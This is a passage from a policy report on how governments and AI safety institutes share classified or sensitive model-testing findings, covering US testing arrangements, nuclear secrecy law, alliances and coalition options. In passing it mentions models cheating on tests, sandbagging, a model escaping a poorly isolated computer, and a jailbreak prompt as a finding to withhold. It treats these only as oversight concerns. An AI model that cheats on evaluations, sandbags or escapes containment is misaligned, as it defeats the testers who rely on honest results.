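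CAISI chairs the taskforce. Its members develop tests, assess risks together and attack models to find their weaknesses, in fields that include nuclear, chemical and biological security. This division of work is sensible because CAISI has agreements with the developers and the other agencies have the classified information. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, so specialists could ask a model questions that they would never send to a company's ordinary servers. But the members are all American, so a foreign institute would need a separate arrangement to see the results.

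In June 2026, President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the security agencies a larger role. It instructs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not mention allied governments.

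Developers can refuse to provide access, but they cannot opt out of the assessment. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA would label models using a test that developers could neither see nor challenge (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). The agency's deputy director said in August that it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026).

CAISI has meanwhile become less open. In June, officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office asked about the reports that month. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the publications had stopped and that the staff now answered informally to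 a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or play down findings to please the industry. Others thought the White House connection might bring the centre more influence and money.

The centre still publishes methods and guidance. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing advice on AI incidents. Other countries have mainly lost its results on particular models, which used to be public. They may also find it hard to learn how the new system works. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents on the framework after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

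### Nuclear weapons information

Nuclear secrets have their own legal category in the United States, called *Restricted Data*. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines it as all information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the material for them, or the use of that material to generate energy, except information the government has removed from the category.

Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whereas other information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The government interprets this rule as covering even information that a private person works out from public sources. In 1979 it persuaded a court to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

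A language model that combined public physics into a workable weapon design could therefore create Restricted Data on a company's computers. Neither the company nor an institute could legally send the design to a foreign colleague, even if nobody had used a secret source.

To share Restricted Data, which includes nuclear weapon design, the United States needs a special agreement under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, not just an ordinary security agreement. It has had such a special agreement with Britain since 1958. A joint AI project with many members would do better to leave nuclear weapon design out and let the few states that already have such agreements handle it separately.

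### How a secret finding crosses a border

Suppose the British institute finds that an unreleased model can shut down the control systems of a power grid, and wants to warn Japan. An official first chooses the classification level. A careful author will separate the warning from the technical details so that the warning can have a lower level and more people can read it.

Britain and Japan also need a *security agreement*, in which they commit to protecting each other's classified information to an agreed standard. They have had one since 2014. Such agreements match the two countries' classification levels, limit how the recipient may use the information, and require it to report leaks. They permit sharing but do not oblige either country to share.

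Japan and South Korea, both members of NAAIMES, had no such agreement until 2016. Before that, they exchanged some information about North Korea's weapons through the United States. During a trade dispute in 2019, South Korea announced that it would end the agreement, then reversed the decision hours before the agreement was due to expire.

Each Japanese reader then needs a *personal clearance*. The government checks the person's background, finances and foreign contacts, which can take months. Japan's older secrecy law dealt mainly with defence, diplomacy, spying and terrorism. A law passed in 2024 extended clearances to economic matters such as infrastructure, including for people in private companies. Without this law, engineers who run the power grid might not have been allowed to read a classified warning about it.

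Official audits show that vetting often causes delays. The US Government Accountability Office put the American security clearance system on its list of high-risk programmes in 2018, partly because clearances took so long. In 2023 Britain's National Audit Office reported that the government's vetting service had missed its targets and that this had affected departments' work.

Reading the finding requires both a clearance and a *need to know*, which means the reader must need it for their job. The Japanese institute's cyber specialist would probably qualify, but a colleague who tests translation would not. This rule limits leaks, but it also keeps out people who might notice a mistake the specialists have missed.

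If Britain shares a classified finding with Japan under *originator control*, Japan may pass it to Australia only with Britain's consent. Governments take this rule seriously. In 2010 an English court published seven paragraphs based on American intelligence about Binyam Mohamed, a former prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, although ministers had warned that the United States might then share less intelligence with Britain. Parliament restricted such disclosures in 2013.

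Finally, both countries need an approved network, since staff cannot send secret documents by ordinary email. Without one, a diplomat could still carry a written report by hand. But even if the report arrived promptly, Japan might be unable to check the finding, because repeating the test would require AI chips inside a secure building and access to the model.

### Why a report with five authors is harder to release

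If Canada and Britain write a secret report together and Canada wants to give it to Japan, Canada needs only Britain's consent. If Canada wrote the report with four other states, it needs the consent of all four. If each state agrees to 90% of requests and decides independently, the chance that Canada may release the report falls from 90% with one partner to about 66% (0.9⁴) with four.

Canada will probably also wait longer, because it needs all four replies, including the slowest. If each reply takes 20 days on average, and is equally likely to arrive on any day that Canada is still waiting for it, the last of the four arrives after about 20 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) ≈ 42 days. By then the model's developer might have released a successor.

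States influence each other's decisions. If the United States agrees, its partners may quickly follow, and an American refusal may end the discussion. A report may also need consent from more states than wrote it. Britain's chapter might use information from Norway, in which case Canada would need Norway's consent as well as Britain's to share it.

Authors can make this easier by marking who supplied each paragraph. Canada could then release its own paragraphs without asking anyone. But the conclusion, which readers abroad most want to see, usually draws on everyone's contributions, so marking paragraphs helps less there. A better solution is to agree on the likely recipients before the work starts and write a version for them. The states could also treat silence as consent after, say, ten working days, at least for results below an agreed level of secrecy.

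### Three models from defence research

Governments have long done secret research together under terms that deal with these problems in advance. The Technical Cooperation Program, for example, grew out of a 1957 agreement between the American and British leaders. Canada joined almost immediately, Australia in 1965 and New Zealand in 1969. The same five countries form the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

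The programme covers military research other than nuclear weapons. Defence scientists meet in groups organised by field, exchange reports and plan experiments, and each government pays for its own part. In 2018, for example, they tested sensors and other equipment for urban operations on the streets of Montreal. The programme resembles the International Energy Agency's task-sharing, except that participants can discuss secrets. Other countries would find it hard to join because the five existing members have built up compatible clearances, networks and habits over decades.

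The United States also has memoranda with individual allies for defence research, development and testing, including one signed with Japan in January 2023. The memorandum with Japan contains general terms on money, secrecy, background information and transfers to other countries. Separate project agreements then specify the tasks, the cost limit and the highest level of secrecy. This arrangement is close to the two-level framework that would suit AI institutes, and it shows that such a framework can handle classified work.

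Arranging to share classified findings can take time. American law requires the government to notify Congress at least 30 days before signing agreements for some cooperative projects. The United States often regards memoranda between governments as binding, while Britain usually treats them as political commitments, so negotiators need to state clearly whether a memorandum is binding.

Australia, Britain and the United States announced the third model of cooperation, AUKUS, in September 2021. Its first part provides Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and its second covers advanced technologies, including AI, cyber and quantum. In a trial in England in April 2023, the three countries used drones and ground vehicles with AI models that identified military targets. They exchanged these models between their systems and retrained them while the drones were flying. Governments can therefore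 share model weights when they own them or have arranged the rights beforehand, though the models in this trial were much smaller and less valuable than a frontier model.

#### Delays and export controls

A security agreement does not replace an export licence. In 2003 the US Government Accountability Office warned that the F-35 fighter programme needed so many export approvals that slow decisions could hold up foreign suppliers. Export approvals might also delay a joint AI project, but the F-35 was a huge industrial project, so the audit can't be used to estimate how long the delay would be.

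These three countries had tried to avoid licences before, through defence trade treaties that the United States signed with Britain and Australia in 2007. The treaties took effect in 2012 and 2013, but companies rarely used them, partly because they excluded many technologies and came with complicated conditions.

For AUKUS, Congress agreed to a broader exemption if Britain and Australia had export controls comparable to America's. The US State Department was not ready to confirm this in April 2024 but did so in August. The exemption began on 1 September. Approved companies and agencies in the three countries can now exchange most defence goods and technical data without individual licences. Technologies on an excluded list still need licences, but officials must normally decide requests connected with an agreement between governments within 30 days and other requests within 45.

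The Australian government estimated that the changes would remove the need for about 900 Australian export permits a year and for individual approval of more than 70% of licensed American defence exports to Australia. These are forecasts of reduced paperwork and do not show that research finished sooner. The exemption took three years to arrange, even among very close allies.

Australia accepted stricter rules in return. Under its 2024 law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside Australia can require a permit, which worried universities with many foreign researchers. The law exempts fundamental research and citizens of listed friendly countries. If a group of AI institutes made similar changes, they could find it easier to work with each other but harder to work with talented people from countries outside the group.

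AUKUS would not solve the problem of model access either. Its main exemption covers military technology, whereas the US Commerce Department controls exports of commercial technology. The department eased its rules for Britain and Australia in April 2024, but this did not protect British users from the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

### What the British and American institutes should share

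States can share secrets through arrangements like those used in defence, but institutes still have to decide which findings to treat as secret. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes asking whether the information could include something a company wants to keep private, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or threaten national security.

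If both answers are no, the institutes should share the information with the whole international network. If either is yes, they should withhold it from the network for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. They should decide other cases individually. Thurnherr applies this to 14 kinds of information:

| Information | Share with the network? | Main reason or concern |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons on running an institute | Yes | New institutes can grow faster |
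| Evaluation standards | Yes | Developers face fewer conflicting demands |
| Risk management standards | Yes | Members can agree on how to estimate risks |
| Testing software, such as Inspect | Yes | Partners can start testing sooner |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Yes | A common reporting system would need them |
| Early safety and evaluation research | Case by case | It may help make models more capable |
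| Risk estimates and forecasts | Case by case | They may encourage attackers to seek a model |
| Detailed evaluation methods | Case by case | They may show how to bring out dangerous abilities |
| Pre-release results, after release | Case by case | Too much detail may damage relations with developers |
| Results of tests after release | Case by case | Same concern |
| Cyber incidents at AI companies | No | Reports may help thieves steal a model |
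| Pre-release results, before release | No | Competitors or rival states may use them |
| Access to unreleased models | No | Same concern |
| Weights, private data and secret methods | No | Same concern |

This is a good starting point, particularly because sharing most of the first group has little downside and could help every member. Thurnherr calls the scheme provisional and says its categories need to be narrower. She wrote it when the British and American institutes had similar roles. Since then, the American government has withdrawn much more of its institute's work from public view.

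#### Three findings

Suppose an institute finds that a released model answers 62% of a set of ordinary chemistry questions correctly. Anyone with an account could run a similar test, and the score would hardly help an attacker. Both of Thurnherr's questions therefore point towards sharing it, but her table lists results on released models as case-by-case. Her questions are a better guide here than the table. If the model has not been released, the same score may be commercially valuable, and the institute should withhold it until the launch.

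The second finding is a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards in most attempts. Thurnherr has no separate category for this. It could count as a test result or a detailed method, both of which require case-by-case decisions. But a leak would clearly make misuse easier, which is a reason to withhold the prompt under her second question.

The scheme is right to restrict the prompt that exposes a flaw, but it should not restrict the fact that the flaw exists, because people in all the member countries may be using the model and a government may need to warn its banks or hospitals. The scheme accounts for the harm from a leak much more carefully than the harm from silence. An institute could tell the developer immediately, give members a short warning, and let one or two trusted partners test whether other companies' models have the same flaw. It could share the prompt more widely after the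 developer has fixed the problem. Software researchers commonly give manufacturers about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Waiting for a fix works less well for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

The last finding comes from an *uplift* study, which compares people who use a model with people who do not. For example, 40% of beginners might complete a dangerous biological procedure with the model's help, and 15% without it. Thurnherr's second question again favours withholding the result from the network, because an attacker could learn from a leak which model to use and where it helps.

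However, health ministries need to know that the danger exists and how certain it is. With 40 people in each group, the difference of 25 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 19 points. The institute could give all members the general conclusion, the size of the study and the margin of error, but show the procedure only to cleared specialists. It should warn the developer first, so that the company can restrict the model before more people hear about the danger.

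### The UK–Canada partnership

Britain and Canada adopted a version of this split on 13 October 2026, when they renewed their 2024 partnership. *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026) announced the renewal during a visit to London by Evan Solomon, the Canadian AI minister. The official British text is *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

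The two governments will regularly exchange information on frontier models, new risks and test methods, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". They will also work on common security standards. They already cooperate on AI through the Five Eyes. In June 2026, the Five Eyes cyber agencies jointly urged organisations to act on the growing risk of AI-assisted attacks. In August, the five countries' security ministers gave AI its own section in the Home Office's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026).

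Using existing channels is practical because Britain and Canada do not need to negotiate a new security agreement, clear a new group of intelligence staff or build another network. The British institute already has some connection with intelligence agencies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Claude Mythos Preview through the institute.

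The partnership is less ambitious about joint work, as the governments will only explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. In 2024 they promised to set up measures for secondments and to share computing resources, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, but the new text does not mention computing. A reporting channel will let Canada hear about a British finding sooner, but Canadian scientists will need model access and computing power to test whether it is correct.

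The published text also does not define "sensitive" or set a deadline for reports. The institutes' staff may lack access to the Five Eyes channels, and would then depend on intelligence officials to pass on the technical details. If a British report contains American information, Canada may still need US consent to use it more widely.

Only four of the ten NAAIMES members belong to the Five Eyes. The EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea would need other channels. If the four send most of their serious findings through the Five Eyes, the other six may receive only findings that are safe to publish, which the Paris Call's signatories have already promised to publish.

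### Sharing more without losing the checks

An *unclassified summary* is the simplest way to share findings with countries that lack a secure channel. American intelligence agencies sometimes divide a report with a "tear line" and put a version for wider circulation below it. An institute could do the same, with a version that states what a model can do and how governments should respond but leaves out the method.

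A summary of classified findings may sound more certain than the evidence behind it. Before the invasion of Iraq, the US government published a summary of its secret assessment of Iraqi weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public version had left out many of the original's qualifications. A summary of an AI test should therefore give the number of trials, the margin of error and any disagreement among the experts. Someone from another government who has read the full report should also confirm that the summary matches it.

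Institutes can instead share a method and keep the data secret. In October 2026 Scale AI, an American company, released DualChem, a chemistry test developed with CAISI. Scale tested about 30 models on 600 expert-written questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The best models answered roughly 67% correctly, and they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Scale withholds the data so that developers cannot train on it. NIST started a programme in July that also tests models on withheld data, and CAISI has worked since March with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on testing models while keeping data confidential, as Edwards reported.

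Several countries could test a model using the same method but different secret questions. Suppose Britain, Canada and Japan each write 200 questions to the same specification, and a model scores 61%, 64% and 58%. At scores near 60%, each result has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the three results agree reasonably well. No country has to reveal its questions to make this comparison. The comparison would catch a leaked or unusually easy set, but not a mistake in the specification, which all three sets would share.

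The same approach can help with safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic and the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons described a filter that detects dangerous nuclear questions. The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it was allowed to share. Anthropic used the list to write artificial conversations for training and testing the filter, and did not need the weapon designs.

*Cleared secondees*, staff with security clearances whom one institute lends to another, can examine what the first two remedies leave out. A Canadian scientist in London could read the raw logs, repeat the analysis and tell the Canadian government whether the conclusion is sound. She could not take the secret details home without British consent, but a trusted colleague's judgment may be more useful to a minister than a short written summary. Secondments take longer to arrange because she needs a clearance, and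 a small institute may not have anyone to spare. Canada would also need to make sure that her office pass and computer account are ready when she arrives, or she could spend her first year waiting for them.

None of these arrangements fully replaces review by outside scientists. Cheating by models and small differences in settings affected earlier tests. Such problems are easier to find when many researchers can read the logs and rerun the experiment. Only a few people can examine a secret test, and seconded staff may share their host's assumptions.

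The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related criticism of the NSA's new role, because the agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that research centres with government contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should assess the standards independently. These centres have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and do not rely on money from AI developers. This would be better than letting the NSA check its own work, but the centres get much of their funding from defence and security agencies. An international project should therefore include reviewers from at least two countries and some academics with clearances.

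Institutes can reduce the problem further by limiting how long they keep results secret. When American officials classify something, they must choose a date or event that ends the secrecy. If they cannot identify an earlier one, the usual limit is ten years, which is far too long for most tests of AI models. Secrecy about a safeguard flaw could end as soon as the developer fixes it, while a laboratory procedure for a dangerous virus may need protection for decades.

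## Which states take part

A government can safely share secrets with only a few partners, but a test standard becomes more useful with every country that adopts it. The best membership for a research agreement therefore depends on the work it covers. The main choices are a few close allies, a coalition of middle powers, or a body that includes both the United States and China. *Middle powers* are states other than those two with enough wealth, skill or standing to influence AI policy.

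| Membership | Possible members | Suitable research | Access and trust | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Australia, Britain, Canada, United States | Unreleased models, classified tests | Secure channels exist, but most access depends on Washington | The EU, Japan and most other states with an AI institute |
| Middle powers | Britain, Canada, the EU, Japan, Kenya, Singapore | Alignment research on open-weight models, test methods, languages | No right to closed models; trust varies between members | The governments with authority over the leading developers |
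| A body with both the United States and China | G20 members | Verification, incident reports, security standards | Includes the leading developers' governments, but they trust each other least | Most small states |

### What governments want

#### The United States

The US government opposes international control of AI but takes part in voluntary technical work. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. President Trump took the same line on 19 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, when he vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry (*Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, The Jakarta Post, 2026). The Associated Press reported that he also wrote that month that the only guardrail AI needed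 was a strong and smart president.

His government has still been willing to agree on texts with other countries. Shortly before the UN meeting, G20 ministers, including those from China and Russia, backed the American-drafted "Carolina Principles" in North Carolina. These advise governments to make rules sector by sector, avoid creating new regulators, and work more closely with companies when evaluating technology, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). That month, Britain and the United States also agreed that their defence ministries' AI offices would work together on military systems (The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*).

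The US government seems to object mainly to bodies with authority over American companies. A research agreement might avoid that objection if its committee could only approve projects, but the government could still stay out because it fears leaks or wants to protect its industry.

#### The dialogue with China

American and Chinese officials met on 20 September to discuss a channel for raising concerns about AI. After Trump met President Xi Jinping later that week, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement of 26 September called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The United States said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", while China said it valued Washington's use of the term.

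The names may reflect different agendas. A dialogue on superintelligence would focus on future systems that people might not be able to control, while a general AI dialogue could also cover the chip trade, which matters more to China. The two governments have not announced any joint research.

China is more open to international bodies than the United States is. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters, and stressed that developing countries should have access to AI. China is not a member of NAAIMES.

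#### The Call for Control

The leaders of Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) in New York on 21 September. The short statement has 22 original signatories, who represent 20 countries and the European Commission. News reports gave different totals, partly because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed.

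The signatories made three demands:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for qualified independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models reach certain levels of capability.

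The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). But the Call is not binding and does not create an agency or define any capability levels (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). It also does not specify which law would make the testing mandatory.

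The second demand is the most useful for joint research, because governments could meet much of it without a new UN body. Five of the ten NAAIMES members supported the Call: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU (through the Commission's president). Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States did not. Britain, France and Japan later signed the Paris Call, so only South Korea and the United States have supported neither declaration. The statement remained open to other leaders.

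#### The Manchester Compact

Britain will host the G20 leaders on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants them to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

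Burnham takes the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis as his model. He told the UN that small working groups had agreed on principles for each country to put into practice (ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026)). One lasting result was the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders set up in 2009. It agrees on standards for banks and reviews how members apply them, but it cannot force a country to comply.

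The comparison suggests that the G20 can create a body quickly, but finance was easier in one respect. Nearly every G20 member had large banks and a regulator to supervise them, so each could apply the principles at home. Most members have no frontier AI developer, so independent checks would depend heavily on the United States and, increasingly, China.

The G20 also works by consensus, so any of its 21 members, including Russia, could block the Compact. The members are 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Only five of the countries signed the Call, along with the Commission's president. The Compact will probably have to be vague about obligations, although the members could agree on test methods or a form for reporting incidents.

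The G20 leaders will meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, before they meet in Manchester (WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026)). The State Department has named economic growth and security as the subjects, according to Report.az's *Госдеп США назвал темы саммита лидеров G20 в Майами* (2026). The leaders are also due to consider the Carolina Principles. The British government has promised that its AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the meeting.

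The British standards and the American principles need not conflict, because a government can adopt a common test without creating a regulator, and the principles encourage evaluation with companies. The main disagreement will be over what happens when a model fails a test. The United States could fairly easily accept a British text that only describes how to test a model, but a requirement to delay a failed model's release would be much harder to accept.

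### A small group of close allies

Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States are the most obvious small group. All four have AI institutes and already exchange secret research as members of the Five Eyes. They could study unreleased models and test whether a model helps with attacks on infrastructure. A group of four can also agree on a project in weeks, and each member will soon notice if another stops contributing.

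The group's main weakness is that the United States controls most of the access. The other three members contribute skilled staff, and Britain has the largest testing budget, but in June 2026 an American order cut off every foreign user of Anthropic's newest models, including those in allied countries. If the United States left, the other three would be in the same position as any other group of middle powers, but with fewer members.

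Their close relationship can also make mistakes harder to catch. If three of the institutes use an answer key from the same American laboratory to judge what a model knows about a weapon, their agreement would be weak evidence that the key is right. Institutes in Tokyo or Paris might use different sources, but they would be outside the group.

Governments outside a small group would receive its warnings without being able to check them. They might then build their own tests, which would waste some of the specialists' time that pooling is meant to save. A small group therefore suits work that needs secrecy, but it is a poor place to write standards for other countries.

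### A coalition of middle powers

The Call's signatories, together with Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, would form a much larger coalition. It would include most of the network's institutes, several strong research communities and speakers of many languages. No single member could stop the work by withdrawing. The coalition would be well suited to studying open-weight models and funding research that everyone can use.

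But the signatories did not have to meet any security standard to support a short declaration. They include Norway, which is in NATO, and Kazakhstan, which has a defence treaty with Russia. They also include Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments some human rights researchers would be reluctant to help. A developer willing to show a model to Norway might refuse if every other signatory had the right to see it too. The whole coalition could do open research together, with sensitive findings shared among only some members.

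The coalition would also need an organiser. Britain has the strongest public institute, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. However, the institute can share only its staff and methods, not its access to unreleased models. Britain might also hesitate to lead a project that annoyed the US government, because that access partly depends on US goodwill.

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Burnham has presented Britain as an "honest broker" because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China. Those relations may help Britain bring governments together, but Beijing is less likely to see it as neutral on secret or military subjects because it belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Singapore would be a more plausible host for meetings on those subjects. In 2025 it held a conference at which researchers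 from China, the United States and elsewhere drew up common priorities for AI safety research.

### A body that includes the United States and China

Rivals have several reasons to work together on safety. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives examples from the Cold War. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear explosion. An accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

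American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. In 2017 China passed Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety papers, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. The two governments have cooperated much less. They held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and their presidents agreed that November to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

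The law is a further obstacle to joint research between the United States and China. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval, and it could restrict CAISI in the same way. The two countries' general science agreement of 1979, renewed in December 2024, now covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies. American officials count AI among those technologies, so a joint project would probably need a separate agreement.

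#### What rivals could study together

Bucknall and colleagues assess cooperation by asking about four risks:

- The research could make the most advanced models more capable in dangerous ways.
- It could help a rival catch up or move ahead.
- It could reveal secrets about other important technology, such as weak points in a power grid.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a *backdoor* (a secret way in) in shared software.

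They apply these to four areas: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or its computers, such as how much computing power a developer used for training. Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software.

| Area | More capable models? | Help for a rival? | Exposure of secrets? | Chance to do harm? |
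|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable if inspectors check only agreed facts | Possible, for chips and data centres | A backdoor could let a state fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by choosing ordinary topics | No direct route, but states can steer standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | Possible, though perhaps only slightly | Less likely, since partners can watch a shared system | Possible for national systems, unlikely for general testing software | Misuse of computers, or backdoors |
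| Evaluations | Only indirectly | Possible, through techniques that bring out a model's best performance | Likely for cyberattacks, unlikely for biased answers | Low for shared questions, higher for joint tests |

Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly put existing knowledge in writing, so working on them together would leak little. A verification method can also limit what an inspector learns. For example, the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory to photograph military sites, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

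Evaluations are riskier because the methods used to measure a model's ability can also improve it. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers later built similar instructions into their products. A state trying to develop a dangerous ability could also use a good test of that ability to measure its progress.

This is a useful way to sort projects, but the ranking of the four areas is less convincing than the distinctions within them. Verification ranks as an easier area than evaluations, yet an inspector in a data centre may learn far more than someone who shares a set of questions about biased answers. Bucknall and colleagues accept that some evaluations would be fairly safe to share, and they do not advise governments to avoid the harder areas. They also compare only the risks, not the benefits. A better test can help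 an institute immediately, while verification has little value until there is an agreement to verify.

The study presents the reasoning of 22 researchers, without an experiment or a survey of officials. None of the researchers lists a Chinese affiliation, so the study is a better guide to American and European worries than to Chinese ones. Beijing might, for instance, object much more strongly to inspections of data centres than to joint tests.

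A group that includes both countries would probably do best to start with a common definition of a serious AI incident and standards for containing models during tests, both of which count as protocols. The incidents of 2026 also gave the two governments a practical reason to work on these, because a model that escapes from a badly isolated computer can attack systems in any country. The governments could then work on protecting model weights, where Bucknall and colleagues suggest sharing general standards without describing anyone's actual defences.

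Joint work on verification should begin before governments need it. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and the results helped the two countries complete a treaty limiting such tests. In an AI equivalent, each country might try to confirm how much computing power the other used in a harmless training run.

A partnership of just two governments would leave other countries to accept rules they had no part in writing. The G20 would include more countries, but Norway, Singapore and Kenya are not members, and Kenya would depend on the African Union to represent it. Members can also be excluded. The United States did not invite South Africa's government to any G20 meeting during its 2026 presidency (Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*).

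### Is research without the United States futile?

A sceptic could argue that middle powers should not bother with joint safety research unless the United States takes part. The leading developers are American, and only the US government can make them open their models to researchers. A coalition without the United States would therefore study the wrong systems, and it would have no way to use its findings, which matter only if American companies act on them.

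The leading developers are mostly American. China and France also have serious developers, but the US lead in computing power is too large for a coalition to close soon. This limits who can build frontier models more than it limits who can study them.

Foreign institutes' access to American models depends only partly on Washington's authority. American companies can give access without being ordered to, and other governments can make it a condition of selling in their markets. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have a somewhat larger economy than the United States. A developer facing a test requirement that cost $50 million a year might leave a country where it earned $20 million, but it would probably comply to keep $400 million from a group of countries. Middle powers would have to apply the same conditions for this to work.

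The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch criticised the Call because a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws and making developers liable (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). This is a good argument for enforcement, but it does not make joint research less useful, because regulators need reliable tests to know when a company has broken the rules.

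A coalition can use its market power to make refusal expensive for a developer, but it cannot guarantee that its testers will see a model before release. The developer can delay the model's release in Europe, as some companies have already done with AI products, and European firms would dislike waiting. The US government could also retaliate with tariffs or forbid a company to provide the access that the EU demands.

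Middle powers are better placed to do research that does not need the newest closed models. They have skilled specialists, although American companies can offer those specialists higher pay. Researchers can use open-weight models to develop methods for detecting sandbagging, then ask a developer or CAISI to try the best methods on closed models.

Middle powers' computing sites are also more useful for research than for competing with American developers, because a project on open-weight models needs a small fraction of the chips in a frontier cluster. Some of these countries have cheap electricity and land that American companies want. In 2025 OpenAI announced plans for large data centres in Norway and the United Arab Emirates, both of which later signed the Call. A host government could ask for computing time for public researchers in return for permits and power. Hosting would not give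 it the right to inspect the models running there, and the US government could still restrict the supply of chips.

The strongest objection to a coalition without the US government's support is that companies may not act on some of its findings. Companies have good reason to adopt a method that makes their models safer at little cost, wherever it was invented, but much less reason to follow a foreign report recommending that they delay a product. The coalition could publish such a report and restrict the model in its own markets, but Americans could go on using it.

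Middle powers can produce useful research without the United States, but they cannot control the release of American models. Their research could also make later cooperation with the United States more likely, because American institutes and companies will have more reason to join a project that already has good tests, money and specialists than one that is only a proposal.

The coalition should keep some projects open to American participants from the beginning, although partners may then delay decisions while they wait to see whether the United States joins. Each project should be useful to the states that have joined, so that it can start without the United States.

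### Free-riding

States can benefit from safety research without paying for it. Suppose a project costs £10 million and is worth £3 million to each of ten states. The states that pay split the cost equally, and all ten can use the results.

| States that pay | Cost to each (£ million) | Net gain to each payer | Gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.33 | −0.33 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 3 |
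| 5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | (none left) |

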